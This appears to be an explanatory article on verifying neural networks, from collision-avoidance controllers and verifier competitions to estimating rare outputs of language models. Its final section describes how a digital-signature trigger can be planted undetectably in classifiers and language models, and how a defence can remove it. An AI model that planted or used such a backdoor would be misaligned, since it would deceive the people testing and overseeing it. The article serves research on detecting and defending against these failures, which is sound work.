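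Rounding remains a problem. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues do not claim that its proofs are guaranteed to be sound. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a specification while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets every constraint with no tolerance when the organisers run the network.

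### A wrong output and a collision are different failures

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes such step-wise questions from multi-step questions about whether a sequence of actions can lead to an unsafe state. A controller can pass every step-wise check and still cause a collision, because small errors can add up over time. Conversely, an output that breaks a written rule may be harmless, as the violations of property 2 show.

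Multi-step questions are harder for a solver because each output affects the next input. A direct query about a three-minute encounter, with one advisory per second, would need 180 copies of a 300-unit network, or 54,000 ReLU units. In ACAS Xu, each advisory also helps select the next network, so the solver must consider up to five networks at every step. The query must also include the motion of the aircraft, which involves sines and cosines.

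Many methods avoid such a query by calculating a region that contains every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each region is somewhat too large, and the excess grows with the number of steps, so the region may eventually include a collision that the real system could never reach.

### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) made the multi-step problem finite by modifying the system to round positions, speeds and headings to a fixed list of values before the network runs. The network then receives only grid points, so testing all of them is exhaustive, whatever the network's size or type.

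They also worked backwards from collisions, which avoids examining the many encounters that end safely:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small sets of states.
2. For each set and each possible turn command, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks at every rounded state in that earlier region, and keep the states where the network would have given that command.
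4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where ACAS Xu is not yet active.

If every branch runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If a branch reaches the starting distance, there is a path from a normal start to a collision.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, which are easier conditions than a real system faces. Their search started from 1,267,200 sets of near-collisions and usually found a path to one within a minute. When they ran the original networks from the start of that path, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

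In one of these cases, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it. Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without the system. A system can score well on this measure while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

The method also proved that the rounded system was safe in all 3.7 million cases when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, whose advice can change between the rounded values. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, fast enough to cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between two checks, so the proof has gaps in time like those between grid points. Bak and Tran point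 out that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

An earlier study took 227 processor-hours to prove a simpler system safe at one fixed pair of speeds. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method took 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, for networks with twice as many units per layer. However, the earlier method analyzed the networks themselves and could allow for sensor errors and pilot delay.

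### What 300 million simulations found

To compare their method with random testing, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each of two kinds of encounter. In the first, both aircraft stay at the same altitude. In the second, their vertical separation shrinks. They drew the starting conditions uniformly from the whole operating range.

| Encounter | Average collisions per batch | Fastest own aircraft in a simulated collision | Fastest found by backward search |
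|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 17.07 | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Shrinking vertical separation | 0.07 | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Random simulation was enough to show that the system was unsafe. In encounters at the same altitude, about one run in 88,000 ended in a collision, so a tester would have found one quickly. In the other kind of encounter, the rate was about one in 21 million, so a batch of 1.5 million runs had only about a 7% chance of finding a collision.

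The simulations were misleading about where the failures were. Nearly all the simulated collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. The slowest intruder in a simulated same-altitude collision flew at 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. A developer who relied on the simulations might have restricted the system to aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second to prevent collisions, but the backward search shows that collisions would still be possible.

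A few seconds before the collision with the slower intruder, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the intruder's position crossed the line directly behind the aircraft. At that point the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although the aircraft have barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the root cause.

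### How much of the domain fails

*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for networks that steer robots, a single counterexample reveals little about how widespread the failures are. To measure the failures exactly, a program can continue branch and bound after the first counterexample. It sets aside each region where it can prove that every input passes or that every input fails, and splits the rest. The total volume of the failing regions is the size of the failure region. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) notes that this exact measurement is *#P-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle such as 3-SAT.

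Probabilistic methods instead list regions that, at a stated confidence, all lie inside the failure region and together cover at least a chosen share of its volume, such as 95%. The list can still miss up to 5% of the volume, including entire separate patches, so an empty list does not certify that there are no failures. The guarantee also applies to volume, not to how often failures occur in use.

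Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, combine sampling with proofs to estimate how often ACAS Xu networks fail when their inputs follow a normal distribution. Their program samples inputs, uses a regression tree to divide the domain near the apparent edge of the failure region, and then computes bounds on the output in each box. The boxes proved safe give a lower limit on the probability of passing, and the boxes proved unsafe give an upper limit. (They call their specification property 2, but describe the failure as "clear of conflict" having the lowest score, whereas Katz and colleagues' property 2 concerns the highest.)

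For one network, Li and colleagues proved in 190 seconds that the probability of passing lies between 92.3% and 97.2%. Random sampling could produce an equally narrow interval much faster. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, about 3,100 random draws are enough at 95% confidence, and a network this small can process them in well under a second. The proof takes longer but guarantees that at least 2.8% of inputs fail and at most 7.7% do. For another network, the interval ran from 98.5% to 100%, which does not settle whether any failure exists. Their method is still fast for its kind, as basic branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks they tested.

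### Safety functions that must hold at every state

Listing failing regions can also help correct a controller while it runs. For a wheeled robot and an aquatic drone, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues recorded the states in which the controller collided during training, then searched the regions around those states for other inputs that led to unsafe actions. They removed these unsafe regions from the area where the robot may operate and used a *control barrier function* to keep it inside the rest.

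A barrier function gives each state a number that shows which side of a safety boundary it is on. If the controller's next action would take the robot across the boundary, a second program changes the action. The robots had no safety violations in the team's tests. However, the search covered only areas near collisions seen in training, so it could have missed unsafe regions elsewhere.

To prove that a system stays safe indefinitely, a barrier function must meet two conditions at every state. Let V(x) be its value at state x, where V(x) ≤ 0 marks the states it classifies as safe, and let f(x) be the state one step later. The conditions are:

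- If V(x) ≤ 0, then x is not a collision or other unsafe state.
- If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

If the system starts with V ≤ 0, the second condition keeps V ≤ 0 at every later step, and the first condition ensures that none of these states is unsafe. If the second condition fails at even one state, this argument fails for every path through that state, and the system's dynamics may take it there repeatedly.

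A *Lyapunov function* works in a similar way, but proves that the system approaches a target. Its value is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it must shrink at every step, for example to at most ρ times its previous value, where ρ is below 1. After n steps it is at most ρⁿ times its starting value. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) presents a spacecraft-docking design in which ρ is 0.772. After 38 steps the function has fallen to less than 1/18,000 of its starting value, which is small enough to guarantee that the spacecraft is within 2 centimetres of the target.

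The choice of method for checking these conditions depends on the form of the function. A grid with a known Lipschitz constant needs the condition to hold with a margin at every point, and so does branch and bound if it only splits boxes. The required drop in a Lyapunov function shrinks to zero at the target, so neither method can complete the proof there. The tester has to treat a small zone around the target separately. A grid would also need about 16 billion points for a rotating spacecraft, which has three angles and three rotation rates, if each were divided into 50 cells.

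For a linear controller and a quadratic function V, algebra can replace the grid. The condition holds at every state if a certain matrix is positive definite, which Jain and colleagues can check with exact fractions in milliseconds for their four-variable docking problem. If V is a neural network, a solver is needed. Jain and colleagues cite FOSSIL 2.0, which proposes neural Lyapunov and barrier functions and checks them with SMT solvers. Clement and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver. Its query is larger than one about a single output because it contains V twice, for the current and next states, and a model of the system's motion.

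### Finding violations before calling the solver

Clement and colleagues build on an earlier training method that alternates between a fast search and a slow proof. A gradient search looks for states that violate the two conditions, and the network for V trains on them. When the search stops finding violations, the mixed-integer solver checks the whole domain. But gradient searches only explore states near their starting points, so the solver often finds a violation elsewhere. Training then resumes, and the slow check must be repeated.

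Clement and colleagues replace the gradient search with one that covers the domain more evenly. They draw random states, label each by whether it violates the conditions, and train many decision trees to predict the labels. New training examples come from the regions that the trees consistently label as violations. These regions may include states that meet the conditions, so the program checks each example before using it. The final certificate still comes from the solver.

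They report shorter certification times on all their test problems and generally larger regions proved safe. They also used one of the proved functions to protect a small racing car on a real track. Before each action, a program predicts the next state and switches to a backup controller if V would rise above zero. The car had no safety violations in these runs. However, the solver's proof is about a neural network that approximates how the car moves under the backup controller. They assume this approximation is exact throughout the safe region, and the guarantee applies to the real car only if it is.

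### Controllers that pass a screen but have no proof

Jain and colleagues tested whether a developer can first search for good controllers and then look for proofs. The controllers had to dock a spacecraft from just over a metre away, without exceeding a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches. Each design paired a linear control law with a quadratic Lyapunov function. The search changed designs at random and kept those with the best simulated performance, without checking any proofs.

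A quick screen rejected designs whose motion would not die out or whose simulated docking runs diverged. Of the 10,680 designs, 9,943 passed, but only 144 had a valid proof that they were stable and obeyed the speed limit. All 144 came from the 560 designs that the searches started with.

| Search | Designs | Passed the screen | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated performance only, including starting designs | 10,680 | 9,943 | 144 |
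| Simulated performance only, new designs | 10,120 | 9,399 | 0 |
| Half the retained places reserved for certified designs, new designs | 10,120 | 7,002 | 515 |

A poor choice of Lyapunov function could explain a missing proof, so Jain and colleagues looked for new functions for the 9,399 controllers and found valid ones for only two. Reserving places for certified designs during the search worked much better, although the simulated measure of performance was the same.

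The other controllers may still be safe. The proof requires an ellipsoid of states that contains every planned starting state, lies entirely within the speed limit and has a function V that shrinks at every step. A controller may keep to the speed limit on every planned approach even if no such ellipsoid exists. One standard controller was stable and broke no speed limit in simulation. The team's methods could not find a proof for it, but another kind of function might provide one.

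A certified limit can also exceed the system's true worst case. In a second task, a spacecraft pursued a target that could manoeuvre freely within a thrust limit. For one controller, the team proved that the miss distance would eventually approach or fall below 2.9 centimetres, whatever the target did. An attack with 5,003 adversarial steps did not push it above 1.3 centimetres, so the true worst case could lie anywhere between the two figures.

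## What solvers cannot do, and what is used for language models

Solvers run out of time or memory on models larger than those that control aircraft and robots, and a finished proof may not hold for the program that actually runs. For language models, there is also no known formula for most of the failures that matter. Researchers therefore estimate or bound how often these models fail.

### Network size and time limits in the 2026 competition

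The annual competition for neural-network verifiers shows what solvers can currently handle. Its main track had 24 sets of problems in 2026, up from the 16 that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025. The 2026 sets contained 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. However, almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters.

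| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

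The number of parameters does not reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 was the largest network, but in some of its problems only one pixel could change. The vision transformers were much smaller, but their proposers had removed the images that a simple method could already verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result needs independent confirmation, because the proposers had also removed most images with counterexamples, so the set would rarely expose a false proof. The organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other sets as incorrect.

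Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this has drawbacks. One competition set draws on six image classifiers trained this way. α,β-CROWN, limited to 1,000 seconds per image, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, and on 14% of the images for the hardest network. One of the classifiers classified 83.5% of its test images correctly but had a proof for only 66%. When the allowed change to each image was four times as large, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly and had a proof for 35%.

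The competition also allows a rough comparison between finding failures and proving their absence. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, follows gradients towards counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting any region. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but completed only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On the sentence classifiers, it found all 662 counterexamples that the winner found.

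SobolBox, which treats networks as black boxes, tests low-discrepancy points and then searches near those with the most extreme outputs. It found 203 of those 662 counterexamples. When it finds no failure, it can also report that the network is safe, although its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound. The organisers accepted 204 of these answers as correct, including 115 for ACAS Xu. A good search can therefore often correctly indicate that a network is safe, but it cannot certify this.

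### Small neighbourhoods of single inputs

Most of the image problems, like those in SoundnessBench, concern *local robustness*, which means that a network gives the same answer throughout a small box around one input. For the vision transformers, each pixel value can change by at most 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. A proof therefore covers one photograph and its nearly identical copies, and a different photograph of the same object needs a new proof. In another set of problems, the proof covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

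Proofs over a whole domain are limited to models with few inputs. One set of 12 problems requires safety functions for control tasks to hold at every state within fixed limits. The states have two to six dimensions, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

### What more hardware adds

Vorobyov and Ilyushin studied whether a second graphics processor lets α,β-CROWN handle larger networks. Their first method splits the weights and the bound calculations between the two processors. For a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, this cut peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

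The same method gave much looser bounds in deeper networks, because it calculates the ranges of some values separately and ignores how those values are related. In one six-layer network, these errors shifted the final bounds by more than 700.

The second method stores half the weights on each processor and assembles one layer at a time. It gives the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks, but it did not reduce memory use during branch and bound. In one test, the weights took 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes that the solver keeps for every unit in every open case took about 1.5 gigabytes.

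Vorobyov and Ilyushin report savings in memory but no gain in speed. Even if a solver could divide its cases perfectly among a thousand processors, it could handle only about ten more splits in the same time in the worst case, because each split can double the number of cases.

Better search can also make solvers somewhat faster. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits several units at once and then works back to find where a proof first becomes possible. On 500 image problems, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

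### Trading certainty for tighter bounds

A verifier can also replace some of its guaranteed bounds with estimates from random inputs. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes PT-LiRPA, a method that runs the network on random inputs from the region, records the lowest and highest value that enters each unit, and uses these ranges to calculate linear bounds on the output.

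Their worked example has two inputs and two layers of two ReLU units. The true output lies between −33 and about 18.9, but bounding each unit separately gives −56 to 32. Most of the excess comes from the second layer, where the guaranteed ranges allow the units' inputs to reach 28 and 32, although they never exceed 22 and 20. With the true limits, the same calculation would give −44 to 20. Random draws can come close to those limits.

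The sample size comes from a result by Samuel Wilks, which uses the same reasoning as the rule of three. After 4,603 random draws, the tester can say with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of inputs would give a unit a value above the highest one sampled. The result does not limit how far above it those values could be, so Marzari and colleagues add estimates from *extreme value theory*, the study of the largest values in random samples.

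With at least 99% confidence, the method certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by worst-case methods. The changes were up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those certified by two earlier probabilistic methods.

The estimates can miss a narrow failure region. If a unit is active on only a millionth of the input region, there is a 99.5% chance that none of 4,603 random samples will activate it. The estimated range would then show the unit as always inactive, and the bounds would omit any failure it causes. Extrapolating from the sampled values helps only if they give some sign that the unit can activate. Marzari and colleagues present PT-LiRPA as a complement to formal proofs, for problems that solvers fail to resolve.

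### Proofs over real numbers and programs that round

The rounding that solvers often ignore can make a deployed program's output depend on the order of its operations. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

The first calculation loses the 1 because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce different outputs on two machines. If the specification required this output to be above 0.5, a proof over real numbers would be correct, but a machine using the first order would still violate the specification.

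Rounding can also cause errors in the solver's own calculations. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine problems that encode logic puzzles as networks. They switched off the tools' initial searches for counterexamples so that the results would depend on the solving step. α,β-CROWN then gave false proofs for two problems on a CPU and for one on a GPU. PyRAT gave two false proofs on a GPU.

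α,β-CROWN had answered every problem in the same set correctly in the 2025 competition, where it used a counterexample search and a different solving method. The search may have hidden the weakness by finding the failures first. Such puzzles are also unusually sensitive to rounding, because a counterexample must meet the constraints exactly, with no margin. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding but report no experiment that isolates the cause.

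Their remedy is *interval arithmetic* with directed rounding. Their solver, JET, runs on graphics processors and stores each number as a lower and an upper limit. It always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between them. On nine problems, JET gave no wrong answers, but it found only two counterexamples, completed no proofs and timed out after five minutes on the other seven. PyRAT's version with guaranteed rounding, which runs on ordinary processors, settled one of the nine.

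Interval arithmetic keeps the proof about the exact network valid, but the deployed program may still behave differently. In the example above, a solver that subtracts first obtains an interval containing only 1, while a program that adds first outputs 0, which is outside that interval. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this gap affects interval analysis and its variants. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

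A developer can reduce the risk by fixing the hardware, software and order of operations, and by requiring a margin larger than the possible rounding error. When n numbers are added in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the error is at most about 6 × 10^(−8) × (n − 1) times the total of their absolute values. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total 100, this bound is about 0.006. In the example above, the bound is about 4, which is too large to be useful.

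The competition faces the same difficulty when it checks counterexamples. Its organisers now run every submitted input with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but cannot settle borderline cases for every other implementation.

*Checkable proofs* guard against errors inside the solver. The solver records why each case is impossible, and a much simpler program checks the record. For example, if a case requires both x ≤ 0.5 and x > 0.6, the record can list the step of subtracting one inequality from the other, which gives the contradiction 0 > 0.1. Larger cases need a multiplier for each inequality, but the checker only multiplies and adds, and it can use exact fractions. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs. A checked proof applies only to the network as the formula describes it, so it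 doesn't account for rounding if the formula leaves rounding out.

### Failures without a formula

A proof covers only the rule and the inputs that someone has written down. The sentence classifiers in the competition show how much this can leave out when the inputs are text. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its developers produced variants of such questions by changing letters, words or phrasing. A separate language model converted each variant into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which the developers reduced to 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the variants of each question and required the classifier to give the right answer throughout the box.

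α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes, counting those of a similar classifier for medical questions. A proof does not cover a rephrased question whose embedding falls outside the box, and it does not examine the model that produces the embeddings. A counterexample is just a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

"The model never gives a harmful answer" is even harder to write as a formula. A list of forbidden phrases misses paraphrases, translations and instructions spread over several replies. Whether an answer is harmful also depends on the conversation. For example, the same advice on a drug dose may be correct for an adult but dangerous for a child.

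A developer could instead use a second model to score each answer for harm, and require the score to stay below a limit. This specification is precise, but a proof would show only that every score stays below the limit. The second model also has failure regions, and a harmful answer that it scores as safe would satisfy the specification.

### Why a grid of prompts covers almost nothing

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. A tester who combines 1,000 templates with 1,000 topics and 1,000 writing styles has a billion prompts, which is 10^(−91) of the total.

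The arguments that can turn a grid into a proof also don't apply to language models. Token numbers are only labels, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated, and a passing result for one implies nothing about the other. Most of the 10^100 prompts are also meaningless strings, so the share that fails is a poor guide to failures in use.

In principle, a solver could still treat the set of prompts as a finite domain, but large language models have billions of parameters. The best verifiers already fail on many of the competition's problems for vision transformers, which use the same attention mechanism and have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

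### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a model produces a given output when its prompts follow a known distribution. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers, and counted a prompt as a hit if the model ranked one chosen token most likely to come next. A program can check this condition exactly, so they did not need to define harm.

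The true token frequencies came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each of eight distributions. The test used tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 model runs. With that many runs, plain random sampling would find even the most frequent of these tokens less than once on average.

The paper's better methods use importance sampling. They use the model's gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's score, and draw those tokens more often. If a prompt is 100 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original, a hit on it counts as one hundredth of a hit.

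The other methods extrapolate from scores inside the model, so they can estimate how often a target token is produced even if no tested prompt produces it. Suppose the target's score is on average 10 points below the highest score of any other token, with a standard deviation of 2. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the target has the highest score about 3 times in 10 million. A rare group of prompts that behaves differently would make this estimate far too low.

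Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two approaches in the tests, and both did better than plain sampling. But the results are estimates for one distribution of prompts, with no guaranteed upper bound. If an importance sampler never finds the relevant prompts, its estimate can be far below the true probability.

### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

A developer may want to know whether a failure absent from a test of a few thousand queries will appear among millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance p that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so p can be above zero even if every sampled answer was safe. When the unwanted behaviour is producing a specific text, the developer can calculate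 p from the probabilities the model gives each token.

The forecast uses the largest values of p in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the relationship between the highest scores and the logarithm of how rarely queries exceed them. If the line continues, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest expected score by the same amount. In terms of p, this divides −ln p by a constant. The table shows an invented example in which the constant is 2:

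| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4 × 10^(−18) |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 × 10^(−9) |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures here, but the trend would already be visible in its elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours including power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemical synthesis. They report that the forecasts could predict failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

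The method forecasts the worst behaviour to expect from more queries of the same kind. The trend it extrapolates may not continue if users change how they ask, or if a few queries trigger the behaviour by a mechanism absent from the test.

### Guaranteed bounds for one prompt

*BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt satisfies a rule. The rule must be *prefix-closed*, meaning that if the beginning of an answer breaks it, every continuation does too. "Never output this e-mail address" is such a rule.

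The program builds a tree of possible answers, using the exact probability that the model gives each next token. Suppose first tokens that break the rule have a total probability of 10%, a permitted token A has 60% and other permitted tokens have 30%. The probability of a compliant answer is then between 0 and 90%. Suppose also that after A, the answer ends half the time, breaks the rule a tenth of the time and otherwise continues. Complete, compliant answers now have a total probability of 30% and violations have 10% + 6% = 16%, so the probability of a compliant answer is between 30% and 84%. This range narrows quickly if the program explores the most likely unfinished answers first.

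In tests on correctness, privacy and secure code, *BEAVER* reports limits 6 to 8 times tighter than those of baseline methods with the same computing budget. It also identified 3 to 4 times as many high-risk cases.

The limits have no statistical error, unlike an estimate from a sample, but they apply only to one prompt and one rule that a program can check. Long answers also spread the probability over many texts. If the model had two equally likely choices for each token, there would be about a million possible 20-token answers, each with a probability of about one in a million. To prove that violations are rarer than one in a billion, the program would have to examine every one of those answers.

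### Triggers that no efficient search can find

All of these methods can miss a failure that someone has deliberately hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can add a secret trigger to a classifier so that no efficient test of its outputs will find it.

The construction uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original. Finding an input on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature, so the result assumes that secure signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. It applies to random tests, grids and directed search,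 provided they use only the model's outputs and a realistic amount of computing time.

Someone who can read the weights may notice the signature check in this construction. A complete solver would eventually find a triggering input, but finding one quickly would again mean forging a signature. For certain simple models with randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues also hide the trigger from people who can read all the weights, under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of a mathematical problem. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends this to neural networks whose developer has scrambled the program with a powerful form of cryptographic obfuscation.

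*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), a later reply by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, shows that a user can sometimes remove a trigger without finding it if the correct answers follow a simple known pattern. For example, if the correct function f is linear with no constant term, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Instead of running the suspect model on x, the user can pick r at random, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. If r is drawn from a suitable distribution, each input looks random on its own, so an attacker who controls x can no longer deliver the trigger. The defence requires the correct answers to have such a structure, which nobody has established for the answers expected of a language model.
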